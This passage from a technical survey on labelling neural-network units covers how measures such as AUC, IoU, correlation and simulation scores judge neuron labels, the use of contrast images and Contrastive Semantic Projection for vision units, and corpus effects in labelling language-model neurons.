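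A label can also be too broad. Suppose "animal" fits the 100 dogs and another 100 images scattered evenly through the rest of the ranking. The table compares all three labels. Where a measure needs a threshold, the top 100 images count as active. For the last three rows, the unit's activation is 1 on those images and 0 elsewhere.

| Measure | "poodle" | "dog" | "animal" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUC, as in INVERT | 0.995 | 1 | 0.75 |
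| AUC, opposite direction | 0.55 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Average precision, ranking by activation | 0.10 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Average precision, ranking by concept value | 0.11 | 1 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.31 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.991 | 1 | 0.990 |

AUC can also be computed in the opposite direction, as the probability that an active image has a higher concept value than an inactive one, with ties counting as half. This version rejects "poodle" but gives "animal" 0.995. Oikarinen and colleagues call it "AUC" and INVERT's version "inverse AUC", so a reported AUC is hard to interpret unless its direction is stated. Accuracy is the share of images on which the unit and the label agree. It is about 99% for both wrong labels because, on most images, the unit is inactive and the label doesn't apply.

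Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that plain AUC does not account for this imbalance and often leads to precise but narrow labels. To correct this, they require a label to fit a minimum share of the dataset. For one unit in ResNet-18, an image classifier, the label with no minimum was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which fitted 0.3% of the images and had an AUC of 0.96. With a minimum of 1%, the label became roughly "public transport or motor vehicles other than cars", and the AUC fell to 0.82. The researcher has to choose the minimum, and cannot tell from AUC alone which of the two labels describes the unit better.

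INVERT also tests whether a unit's activations on inputs with and without the concept differ by more than chance. This guards against labels unrelated to the unit. For example, a deliberately poor label for one unit got a p-value of 0.35. The test does not catch labels that are too narrow, such as "poodle" in the example above, which would pass easily.

Labelling methods can be tested on the output units of an image classifier, because each unit stands for one class and the class name is its correct label. Across three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of output units, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. Network Dissection was at a disadvantage in this test because it had only rectangles around the objects instead of their outlines. On two networks trained to outline objects, INVERT scored 99% to Network Dissection's 95% on one, and the two methods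 tied on the other.

A high score shows only that a label beat the other candidates. INVERT first labelled one ResNet-18 unit "African chameleon". After Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text to the dataset, the best label became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

### How CLIP-Dissect discounts labels that fit everything

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) gets the concept vectors from CLIP, so the candidate labels can be any list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English.

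One of the measures they tried is weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI), which has the same form as MILAN's score. If $B$ is the set of images that most activate the unit, the score for a label $t$ is

$$\text{WPMI}(t) = \sum_{x \in B}\log p(t \mid x) - \lambda \log p(t).$$

CLIP gives $p(t \mid x)$, the probability of the label for one image. The first term is therefore the log of the probability that all the images in $B$ fit the label. The second term uses the average of that probability over the top images of every unit in the layer, so a label that fits every unit's images loses most of its score.

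Suppose λ is 1 and "animal" fits this unit's top images with a probability of 0.5, against an average of 0.4 across the layer. "Animal" then scores log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.2. If "poodle" has a probability of 0.3 for this unit and an average of 0.01, it scores log 30, or about 3.4. The discount depends on how many units a label fits rather than how many inputs, so "animal" would lose little in a layer with few animal units.

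The version CLIP-Dissect uses, SoftWPMI, weights each image by how likely it is to belong in $B$. The weights fall from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the 100th and are zero for all others. Although CLIP-Dissect runs on the whole dataset, each unit's label depends only on its top 100 images, so the method automates the naming step of top-activation ranking.

For the output units of ResNet-50, SoftWPMI's labels were the correct class 77% of the time on average over four probing datasets, compared with 61% for WPMI and 10% for cosine similarity. With ImageNet photos as the probing dataset, SoftWPMI reached 95%. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that do not activate the unit strongly. Its sensitivity to baselines may also have lowered its score, since CLIP's raw similarity values are rarely near zero, even for labels that do not fit.

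Graded judgements can identify a unit's concept even when no probing image shows it. CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units using a probing dataset with no dogs. Some of those images can still activate the unit more strongly and match the breed's name better than others do. A binary concept vector for that breed would contain only zeros, so its IoU would be zero.

### The simulation score

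For language models, the best-known score comes from a 2023 OpenAI study by Bills and colleagues. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe its three steps:

1. A language model, the explainer, sees the 20 passages that most activate a unit out of 50,000 and writes a label.
2. Another model, the simulator, receives only the label and predicts the unit's activation at each token of some text.
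3. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

In the study, GPT-4 wrote the labels and simulated the units of a much smaller model, GPT-2 XL. The simulator's predictions act as the concept vector. A low score can therefore mean that the label is wrong, that no short label could describe the unit, or that the simulator applied a good label badly. Larger simulators did better but did not match human performance.

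Scores were generally low. In one layer used for a comparison, the average unit scored 0.147, even though half of the test text came from passages that strongly activated the unit. Bills and colleagues mixed these passages with random text because most units activate so rarely that a small random sample may contain no activations. They also reported results on random text alone.

Top-and-random sampling makes it hard to reject a label that is too broad. In the dog example, "animal" wrongly covers 100 of the 10,000 images. A sample of 25 top images and 25 random ones would contain an average of 0.25 of these images, so "dog" and "animal" would usually get the same score. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a language feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers all of the feature's activations but also many tokens on which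 it is inactive, and simulation scoring tends to favour such broad labels.

This may explain why Huang and colleagues found that labels predicted activations poorly even for units in the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own assessment. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampling. Weighting each sampled input by the number of inputs it represents can correct for this. If raters judge 50 of the top 100 images and 50 of the other 9,900, each judged image should count as 2 in the first group and 198 in the second.

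The simulation score also works for images. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) used SigLIP as the simulator. *LINE* followed this procedure in 2026, calculating the correlation on the ImageNet or Places365 validation images.

### Testing the measures with damaged concept vectors

To compare measures, Oikarinen and colleagues started with labels they took to be correct and altered the concept vectors in two ways. In the missing-labels test, each input that showed the concept had a 50% chance of losing its mark, which imitated a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. In the extra-labels test, they marked random additional inputs until the number of marked inputs doubled, which imitated a label that is too broad.

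A good measure should give the damaged vector a lower score. The score had to fall by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a tiny drop could be noise. A measure passed if the score fell by this much for more than 90% of units in both tests, averaged over eight sets of real units in vision and language models, and again in simulations with ideal units that match their concept exactly.

The first two columns of figures below give the percentage of real units whose score dropped. The last column comes from a separate test on units of known function, where a perfect score is 1.

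| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| Average precision, ranking by concept value | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| IoU and F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| $P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept})$ | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| WPMI | 96% | 59% | 0.80 |
| AUC, opposite direction | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
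| AUC, as in INVERT | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| $P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active})$ | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

The five measures that passed were Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, average precision, IoU and F1. WPMI was borderline because its result depended on settings such as λ. Average precision with the ranking by activation was also borderline. It passed on real units but failed the simulated extra-labels test when the concept covered half of the inputs.

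Most of the failures occur because the concepts are rare. For an ideal unit whose concept covers 10% of the inputs, removing half of the marks lowers INVERT's AUC by 0.026. The drop is 0.0025 at 1% and 0.0003 at 0.1%, the frequency of a single class in ImageNet. It shrinks because the unmarked dogs make up a smaller share of the images that the marked dogs are ranked against. The drop in accuracy shrinks in the same way, but IoU falls by 0.5 and F1 by a third at any frequency. This matters especially for SAE features, which activate rarely.

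Because random damage might not resemble a real labelling mistake, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet with real narrower and broader categories, such as a subclass in place of a random half. The same measures passed. For units in hidden layers, they treated the label with the highest IoU as correct, which could favour IoU. This weakness does not affect the simulations.

The averages also hide one poor result. In the missing-labels test on the output units of a scene classifier, IoU and F1 dropped for only 57% of units, while average precision dropped for 84% and correlation for 99%.

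### Ranking measures on units of known function

For the last column of the table, Oikarinen and colleagues scored every combination of unit and label in ten set-ups and checked whether the correct combinations ranked above the incorrect ones. Most of the units were output units, whose function is known from training. Correlation did best, at 0.88, while P(concept | active), the usual check against the top inputs, got 0.67.

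That 0.67 is an average of very different results. When the candidate labels were the 1,000 ImageNet classes, P(concept | active) scored 0.999. After the team added units and labels for broader categories, such as dogs in general, its score fell to 0.08, while correlation fell only from 0.9998 to 0.94. Checking the top inputs is enough when labels exclude one another, but not when one label includes another, as "dog" includes "poodle". Any list of ordinary words contains such pairs.

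In practice, labelling mostly concerns hidden units, which may behave differently from output units. A good measure must also pass the damage tests, but passing them is not enough. Cosine passes both and comes second on known units, even though it is sensitive to a unit's baseline. Correlation has the best results without that flaw and needs no threshold, so it is the safest default when the concept vector covers a representative sample of inputs.

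### Why generated inputs favour narrow labels

Some evaluations use a generative model to create inputs from the label. To test "poodle", a researcher might generate 50 pictures of poodles and compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photos. *CoSy* scores labels this way, using the mean activation difference and an AUC computed in the same direction as INVERT's.

The ordinary photos count as lacking the concept even though some may show it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the concept vector is therefore missing labels. Measures that are sensitive to missing labels would give a correct label a lower score, so researchers choose measures that are not, but they cannot use these measures to reject a label that is too narrow. For example, a unit that responds to all dogs would activate strongly on the 50 poodles and weakly on most photos, so "poodle" would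 score about as well as "dog".

One solution is to use generated inputs only for P(active | concept) and obtain P(concept | active) from real inputs that activate the unit. Huang and colleagues did this and combined the two into an F1 score. Another solution is to have a model check every input, including the ordinary ones, for the concept.

### Errors in the concept vector and small samples

No measure can correct a concept vector that is wrong. In the test with broader categories, replacing the true ImageNet labels with SigLIP's judgements lowered correlation's score from 0.94 to 0.70. Average precision fell less, from 0.88 to 0.75, and became the best measure. These losses are larger than the differences between the leading measures, so it is worth checking a sample of the judgements by hand. Human judgements are noisy too, though in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) human raters and SigLIP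 ranked the labelling methods in the same order.

Judging every input also takes a lot of work. P(concept | active) is popular partly because raters need to see only the active inputs, while correlation requires them to judge inputs from the whole range of activations.

A score from too few inputs can be misleading even if every judgement is right. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a score on a probing dataset may be from its true value. For AUC in INVERT's direction, on $n$ random inputs of which a share $\rho$ show the concept, the error is at most

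$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 images, a concept found in 0.1% of them and 95% confidence, this limit is 0.43, which covers almost the whole range between chance and a perfect score. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 740,000 images. This is a worst-case limit, and the actual error will usually be smaller.

The limit for accuracy is only 0.014 on the same 10,000 images, and accuracy settled fastest in the simulations. But a precise estimate of accuracy helps little with a rare concept, since wrong labels score almost as high as the right one. The precision of an IoU estimate depends on how many inputs activate the neuron or show the concept, so a researcher can keep adding data until there are enough of those inputs.

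Trying many labels makes the problem worse because one may score well by luck. For a list of 20,000 words, the formula requires about 3.7 times as many inputs to guarantee the same margin for every word at once as for a single word. Yan and colleagues also propose labelling the unit repeatedly on random resamples of the probing dataset and reporting a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. If the set includes both "dog" and "poodle", there is not yet enough data to distinguish between them.

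## Labelling vision neurons with similar images that do not activate them

If every top image for a unit shows a spider on a web, the labels "spider" and "web" both fit. A contrast image, which resembles a top image but barely activates the unit, can help us choose between them. If a photo of a similar spider without a web leaves the unit inactive, "spider" is probably wrong.

Contrast images have improved labels in most tests, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the measure. A method that relies too much on contrast images can replace a correct label with a wrong one.

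### Choosing the contrast images

Bouanani and colleagues give each top image a contrast image of its own:

1. Take the images in the probing dataset that most activate the unit.
2. Convert every image in the dataset into a vector with CLIP.
3. Set aside all images that activate the unit below its mean activation over the dataset.
4. For each top image, choose the image from that group whose vector is closest to its own.

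In the first section's example of dogs on grass, the unit's mean activation over the seven photos is 5.4. Its activations on the two photos of bare lawns are just above the mean, so only the two photos of dogs indoors qualify. Each photo of a dog on grass is paired with a photo of a dog indoors, and the obvious difference between them is the grass.

A contrast image may still show the concept weakly, because any image with activation below the mean qualifies, even one just below it. The dataset may also contain no close match for the top image. If all its spiders sit on webs, the nearest inactive image might be a beetle on a leaf, which differs from the top image in too many ways to show which feature the neuron responds to.

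Absorption in SAE features is another risk. If a feature responds to every dog except poodles, its contrast images could be poodles, which would count as evidence against the label "dog".

### Removing the words that both sets share

The idea of using contrast images to label units came from FALCON, a method that Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, designed mainly for the final layer of image models. FALCON crops each top image to the region that most affects the unit, then uses CLIP to find the five closest captions in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. It splits the captions into words and scores each word $w$ over the set of top images $T$:

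$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \text{highest similarity between } x \text{ and a caption containing } w.$$

An image adds zero if none of its five captions contains the word. Words that score above 0.08 become candidates. This threshold is low, since if the captions match their images with a similarity of 0.3, a word passes when it appears in the captions of three images in ten.

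FALCON then looks for images that activate the unit below its mean but produce values close to those of the top images in all the layer's other units. It extracts words from these contrast images in the same way and deletes them from the candidates. For one unit, the top images showed komondors, a breed with a corded white coat. The contrast images showed other white dogs, so FALCON removed "dog" and "white" and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". For another unit, the contrast images showed ordinary vans, which left "ambulance" and "side".

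In a study of 115 units, raters saw images that activated a unit and similar images that did not, and chose the description that fitted only the first group. They chose FALCON's 86% of the time, MILAN's 13% and Network Dissection's 0.1%. This test favoured FALCON, which builds its labels to meet that condition. The result shows that the labels distinguished the two groups of images shown, but not how well they would predict the unit's activation on other images.

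Deleting words is also a crude correction, as Bouanani and colleagues point out. Removing a partly relevant word can make the label worse. Without "dog", the words "shaggy" and "coat" could describe a sheep.

The more serious limit is that few units can be labelled. Kalibhat and colleagues label a unit only if more than ten images activate it above a threshold 16 standard deviations over the layer's mean. They estimate that roughly 20% of units qualify, but the share varied widely among the seven versions of ResNet-50 they tested. The highest was 26%, two others had 6% and 8%, and the version trained on class labels had only 0.7%. In the tests for *CoSy*, FALCON could be applied only to layers 2 to 4 of ResNet-18.

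Even strongly activated units often had top images with nothing obvious in common. One responded to both rockets and morel mushrooms, and another to fly agaric mushrooms and corals. The images that activated both units showed only morels. Kalibhat and colleagues therefore labelled groups of units, which covers more of the layer but does not identify what each unit responds to.

### Showing contrast images to a vision-language model

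In April 2026, Bouanani and colleagues returned to single units and used contrast images at two stages. In the first, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) writes candidate labels.

The model received a grid of nine top images and had to name three concepts, of at most four words each, that all the images shared. In the contrast version, it also received a grid of the nine matching contrast images and had to name concepts present in every image of the first grid and absent from the second.

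They tried both prompts on 200 SAE features from a CLIP model, using InternVL models of three sizes. With contrast images, the 600 labels included an average of 529 different ones, up from 390 without them. The average label grew from 10.7 to 13.1 characters. This suggests that the labels were more specific, but not necessarily more accurate.

The simulation score is better evidence of accuracy. It rose significantly for all but one of the InternVL models, and by more than 18% for the largest InternVL3 model. For one feature, the top images showed women in many settings and the contrast images showed mostly men. The ordinary prompt produced labels about human activity, while the contrast prompt consistently produced labels about women.

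### How Contrastive Semantic Projection works

The second stage chooses among the candidates. Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) extends SemanticLens, a method from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025). SemanticLens averages the CLIP vectors of a unit's top images and picks the label whose text vector is closest to the average. If most of the images contain a spider, the average will point partly towards "spider", whether or not the spiders affect the unit's activation.

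CSP reduces this problem by subtracting from each top image's vector the part it shares with its contrast image. If $p$ is the vector of the top image and $n$ that of the contrast image, both with length 1, the corrected vector is

$$v = p - \gamma\,(p \cdot n)\,n.$$

The dot product $p \cdot n$ is the similarity of the two images, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. CSP leaves $p$ unchanged when $\gamma = 0$ and removes the component of $p$ in the direction of $n$ when $\gamma = 1$, an operation known as projection.

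CSP then adds up the corrected vectors, weighting each in proportion to how strongly its top image activated the unit. A label's score is the dot product of this sum with the label's text vector, and CSP picks the label with the highest score.

### A worked example: the spider and the web

CLIP vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the effect. Let the first number measure how much an image shows a web and the second how much it shows a spider. The label "web" is then (1, 0) and "spider" is (0, 1). A top image of a large spider on a web is (0.6, 0.8), and its contrast image, a spider on a leaf, is (0, 1).

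The similarity of the two images is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. At $\gamma = 1$, the corrected vector is

$$(0.6,\ 0.8) - 0.8 \times (0,\ 1) = (0.6,\ 0).$$

At $\gamma = 0.5$, CSP subtracts half as much and the result is (0.6, 0.4). The labels score as follows:

| Label | No projection | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| spider | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| web | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

"Spider" wins before the projection and "web" wins after it. Any $\gamma$ above 0.25 would be enough here.

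The choice of $\gamma$ matters more if the list also contains "spider on a web", with a vector of about (0.71, 0.71). That label scores 0.99 without projection and 0.71 at $\gamma = 0.5$, ranking above "web" in both cases. At $\gamma = 1$ its score drops to 0.42, and "web" ranks higher. The contrast image shows that a spider alone does not activate the unit, but it does not show whether a web alone does. Testing that requires an image of an empty web.

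Bouanani and colleagues found such an image for a real SAE feature. Almost all of the feature's top-activating images contained a spider, and the other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", while CSP gave the label "spider web". The image with the fifth-highest activation showed a web with no spider. Images generated from "spider web" also activated the feature strongly, while those generated from the other labels did not.

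Subtracting the whole contrast vector would be simpler, but it removes too much. In the example, it gives (0.6, −0.2), which favours labels unlike spiders instead of ignoring similarity to spiders. Bouanani and colleagues tested plain subtraction on the vectors and on the label scores, and both versions did worse than CSP.

### The comparison on natural images

The main experiment covered 200 units from each of four models: the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and two SAEs trained on a CLIP model. The units were those with the highest mean activation, so the results may not hold for units that activate rarely.

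For each unit, Bouanani and colleagues used 30 pairs of top and contrast images from ImageNet. The basic list of candidate labels consisted of the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset. They repeated the experiment after adding labels that a vision-language model had written from top images alone, and again with labels from the contrast prompt.

They compared CSP with SemanticLens, CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations, which fits a unit's whole range of activations with a weighted combination of labels. Each method's labels received three scores:

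- the unit's mean activation on images generated from the label, as a percentage of its highest activation in the probing dataset
- the AUC for separating those generated images from 500 random photos
- the simulation score on natural images, with SigLIP as the simulator.

The table gives averages over the four models. In each cell, the first figure is for the class names alone and the second is for the list with contrast-prompt labels added.

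| Method | Activation on generated images | AUC | Simulation score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SemanticLens | 35.7%, 39.6% | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.233, 0.248 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5%, 42.5% | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.237, 0.251 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1%, 40.1% | 0.87, 0.88 | 0.276, 0.283 |
| CSP, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 39.5%, 44.1% | 0.85, 0.89 | 0.244, 0.258 |
| CSP, $\gamma = 1$ | 40.9%, 45.0% | 0.87, 0.90 | 0.242, 0.257 |

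On generated images, CSP with $\gamma = 1$ beat the three older methods for every model and every list of labels. Its average activation across all of these was 14% higher than with SemanticLens, 11% higher than with Linear Explanations and 6% higher than with CLIP-Dissect. With the class names alone, all three differences were statistically significant. The weaker setting, $\gamma = 0.5$, did worse than CLIP-Dissect in 3 of the 12 combinations of model and list.

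The source of the candidate labels mattered about as much as the method for choosing among them. Adding labels written from top images alone raised activation on generated images by an average of 8%, and CSP chose one of the added labels for 27% of units. For labels from the contrast prompt, the figures were 10% and 38%.

For example, one ResNet-101 unit responded to scenes with several trees, but the first list had no good label for that, and CSP chose "cedar of Lebanon". Images of that tree activated the unit at only 7% of its maximum. The contrast prompt added "natural forest setting", which CSP then chose, and images matching the new label activated the unit at 25% of its maximum.

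Bouanani and colleagues also varied the strength of the projection. For ResNet-50, activation on generated images rose steadily from 28.6% at $\gamma = 0.1$ to 34.4% at $\gamma = 1$. For one of the SAEs, it rose from 52.6% to a peak of 58.4% at $\gamma = 0.9$ and then fell to 57.2%. The weighting by activation stayed the same, so these gains come from the projection.

CSP worked best with about 30 to 40 pairs. Increasing the number from 30 to 100 lowered its score for ResNet-50 by about 4%, compared with 14% for SemanticLens, which gives weakly activating images the same weight as the strongest.

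### What the leads on each measure show

CSP's lead on generated images shows that images matching its labels tend to activate the labelled units strongly, but not that the labels cover everything that activates those units, because these tests favour narrow labels. For one ResNet-50 unit, CSP chose "thatch palm", Linear Explanations chose "palm" and SemanticLens chose "resort area". "Resort area" describes the usual background, but "thatch palm" is too narrow if the unit responds to all palms, in which case "palm" is the right label.

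The simulation score can reveal when a label is too narrow. Linear Explanations scored clearly higher than the other methods on this measure, so its labels better predicted how a unit responds across natural images. Part of this lead arose because the method fits labels to the full range of activations using similar graded judgements, which is close to what the score measures.

Comparing CSP with SemanticLens, which uses the same top images without contrast images, is a fairer test of the projection. CSP's simulation score was slightly higher for all four models, averaging 0.242 against 0.233. The score should have been lower if CSP merely made labels narrower, so the projection seems to correct some real errors, but the improvement is far smaller than the one on generated images.

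### When the projection removes part of the concept

The projection assumes that a contrast image shows the incidental features and nothing of the unit's own concept. The two often overlap. Suppose the vector of a top image is $\alpha c + \beta f$, where $c$ is the concept and $f$ is the incidental feature, and the contrast image is $f$ alone. CSP then gives

$$v = \alpha c + \big[(1-\gamma)\beta - \gamma\alpha\,(c \cdot f)\big] f.$$

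The first term in the brackets is what remains of the incidental feature, and it disappears at $\gamma = 1$ as intended. The second is an unwanted loss, which grows with the overlap $c \cdot f$ between the concept and the feature.

This loss probably explains a strange error that Bouanani and colleagues report. The older methods that rely on top images correctly labelled an SAE feature "elephant", but CSP with $\gamma = 1$ labelled it "elephant tree", which is a plant. The contrast images showed other animals from the same habitat, so the projection removed what elephants share with other animals. With $\gamma = 0.5$, CSP chose "African elephant".

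An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the three dimensions are "specific to elephants", "animal" and "plant". An image of an elephant and the label "elephant" are both (0.6, 0.8, 0), another animal is (0, 1, 0), and "elephant tree", a plant whose name contains the word "elephant", is about (0.7, 0, 0.7).

| Label | No projection | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
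| elephant | 1 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| elephant tree | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Elephants are animals, so removing "animal" takes away most of the correct label's score but does not lower the wrong label's score.

Units that respond only to a combination of two things can also be mislabelled. If a unit responds only to cats in cartons, its contrast images may show cats elsewhere, and full projection could change the label from "cat in carton" to "carton". Checking the unit's activation on an image of an empty carton would reveal the mistake. It is therefore sensible to run CSP at more than one value of $\gamma$ and look closely at any unit whose label changes.

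### The skin-lesion test

Bouanani and colleagues also applied CSP to a CLIP model specialised in skin lesions. They trained an SAE on it with ISIC 2019, a set of about 25,000 close-up photos of benign and malignant lesions. They then labelled 64 of the SAE's features, using 16 image pairs for each. The basic list of labels contained only the dataset's eight diagnoses. The table shows the simulation scores for each list, with standard errors of roughly 0.02 to 0.03.

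| Method | Eight diagnoses | Plus labels from top images | Plus labels from contrast prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.229 |
| SemanticLens | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.140 | 0.129 | 0.185 |
| CSP, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.253 |
| CSP, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.216 |

CSP with $\gamma = 1$ had the lowest score of all when only the eight diagnoses were available, and CSP at either strength did worse than SemanticLens. The reason is that close-ups of skin look very similar to CLIP: the average similarity between top and contrast images was 0.96. For a pair with that similarity, full projection leaves a vector of length

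$$\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28,$$

compared with 0.6 for the spider images, whose similarity was 0.8.

The small remainder contains every difference between the two photos, including lighting, skin tone and errors in the CLIP vectors, but it lacks the part they share, which may include much of the unit's concept. Its shorter length would not matter in itself, because every label's score would shrink by the same proportion. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a component of length 0.48 remains in the shared direction, so the incidental differences have less influence on the label.

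The best score in the table, 0.253, came from $\gamma = 0.5$ with labels from the contrast prompt. It is only about one standard error above CLIP-Dissect's 0.229, so it is weak evidence that CSP is better for these images. Contrast prompts helped more consistently. Every method scored higher with their labels than with labels written from top images alone, though CLIP-Dissect barely improved.

For one feature, the top images all contained hair. When labels were written from top images alone, every method chose "hair shafts present". With contrast-prompt labels, CSP and SemanticLens chose "dense scalp hairs". For another feature, several methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photos were taken. The contrast images were also close-ups of this kind, so that label could not explain why the feature activated on one set and not the other. It is unknown whether such labels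 would help a dermatologist, and Bouanani and colleagues say domain experts would need to judge this.

The best value of $\gamma$ was 0.4 or 0.5 for the skin lesions with added labels, but 0.9 or 1 for natural images. No established rule exists for choosing $\gamma$, but Bouanani and colleagues suggest tuning it on held-out data. An average similarity close to 1 between the paired images is an early sign that full projection is risky.

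### A test that uses real pairs of similar images

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, November 2026), a study by another group, tested explanations of SAE features on pairs of natural images that the underlying model represented similarly but that activated the feature very differently. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, received an explanation of the feature and predicted which image activated it more, a task where guessing would be right half the time. This method uses neither generated images nor scores from CLIP-like models.

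Some explanations contained only the images with the highest activations, and others also included images with low activations. Adding the low-activation images raised accuracy from 66.3% to 73.0% for 1,000 features from the image model DINOv3 on a dataset of birds. Accuracy improved in all eight combinations of dataset and model, by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

These low-activation images were the ones that activated the feature least, not the nearest neighbours of the top images. On a dataset of birds, though, any inactive image also shows a bird. The gain was smallest on ImageNet, where an inactive image could show almost anything. This fits the idea that contrast images should be similar to the top images, but the ImageNet pairs were also easier to tell apart from the start.

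In a smaller test on 200 bird features, where the explanation was a written description instead of images, contrast images raised accuracy from 62.9% to 67.3%. The benefit therefore extended to labels in words, the form that most researchers need. A label that is too narrow would often fail this test because it may fit neither image in a pair, so the result is useful support for contrast images beyond the tests on generated pictures.

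Gu and colleagues also scored the descriptions by their CLIP similarity to the images. The scores ranged only from 0.202 to 0.204, even though some descriptions led to clearly better predictions than others. This could be a problem for CSP, which relies on CLIP both to find contrast images and to choose the label. If CLIP can't distinguish two kinds of plumage, CSP may be unable to choose between their labels, however well a vision-language model has described the difference.

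## Describing language-model neurons with texts that can refute the description

A text that fits a label but leaves the neuron inactive is direct evidence against the label. Researchers call such contrast examples near misses or hard negatives. They are easier to make for language than for images, because one can change a single word and keep the rest of the sentence. Yet the usual automated tests compare activating texts with random ones, and a label can get a perfect score even if half of what it covers never activates the neuron.

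### From simulation to yes-or-no tests

Most later work follows the pattern of the simulation score, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. One language model writes a label for a neuron, and another predicts the neuron's activations from the label. The team labelled about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and about 1,700 of the labels scored at least 0.8.

Simulation is slow because the second model has to predict an activation for every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI tried two cheaper tests on SAE features:

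- In detection, a scoring model reads the label and several passages and decides which passages activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage carry marks, and the scoring model decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The marks are on the activating tokens in correct items and on other tokens in incorrect ones.

The usual score for both is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of correct items accepted} + \text{share of incorrect items rejected}\right).$$

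A scoring model that accepts everything gets 0.5. EleutherAI estimated that, with GPT-4o mini, each test would cost 125 dollars per million features and simulation would cost 4,700 dollars. The average of the two test scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so the tests cannot simply replace simulation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the full method. *automating interpretability with agents 2* calls Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the method, the current standard for labelling SAE features.

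EleutherAI also changed the labelling model's input from a list of tokens and numbers to running text with the activating tokens marked. The texts can come from the whole range of activations. Labels based only on the top texts were narrower and scored worse, but this comparison somewhat favours the wider sample because the test texts also came from the whole range.

*Circuit Insights* divides a feature's activations into 20 bins and draws 100 texts, weighting each text by $1/n^{0.9}$, where $n$ is the number of texts in its bin. A bin with 100 times as many texts as another therefore supplies only about 1.6 times as many examples.

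### How the corpus decides the label

Sampling more widely cannot reveal a pattern that is missing from the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, demonstrated this with BERT, a language model that can represent a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron's activation and ran about 625,000 sentences from four corpora through the model. For neuron 221, three of the corpora suggested three unrelated labels:

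| Corpus | Sentences that most activated neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | Events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Novels | People taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie |

Someone using only one of these corpora would have had good reason to be confident in the label. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

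Bolukbasi and colleagues then repeated the exercise with random directions, which combine all 768 numbers using random weights. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets for neurons, 82% of the 33 sets for random directions and 14% of the 29 sets of random sentences. A clear pattern in the top texts is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a more meaningful unit than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. With samples this small, the true difference between neurons and random directions could be larger than two percentage points, but the gap between either of them and random sentences is too large to be due to chance.

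BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each corpus also occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could usually identify which corpus a vector came from. The furthest sentences in a given direction therefore differ from one corpus to the next.

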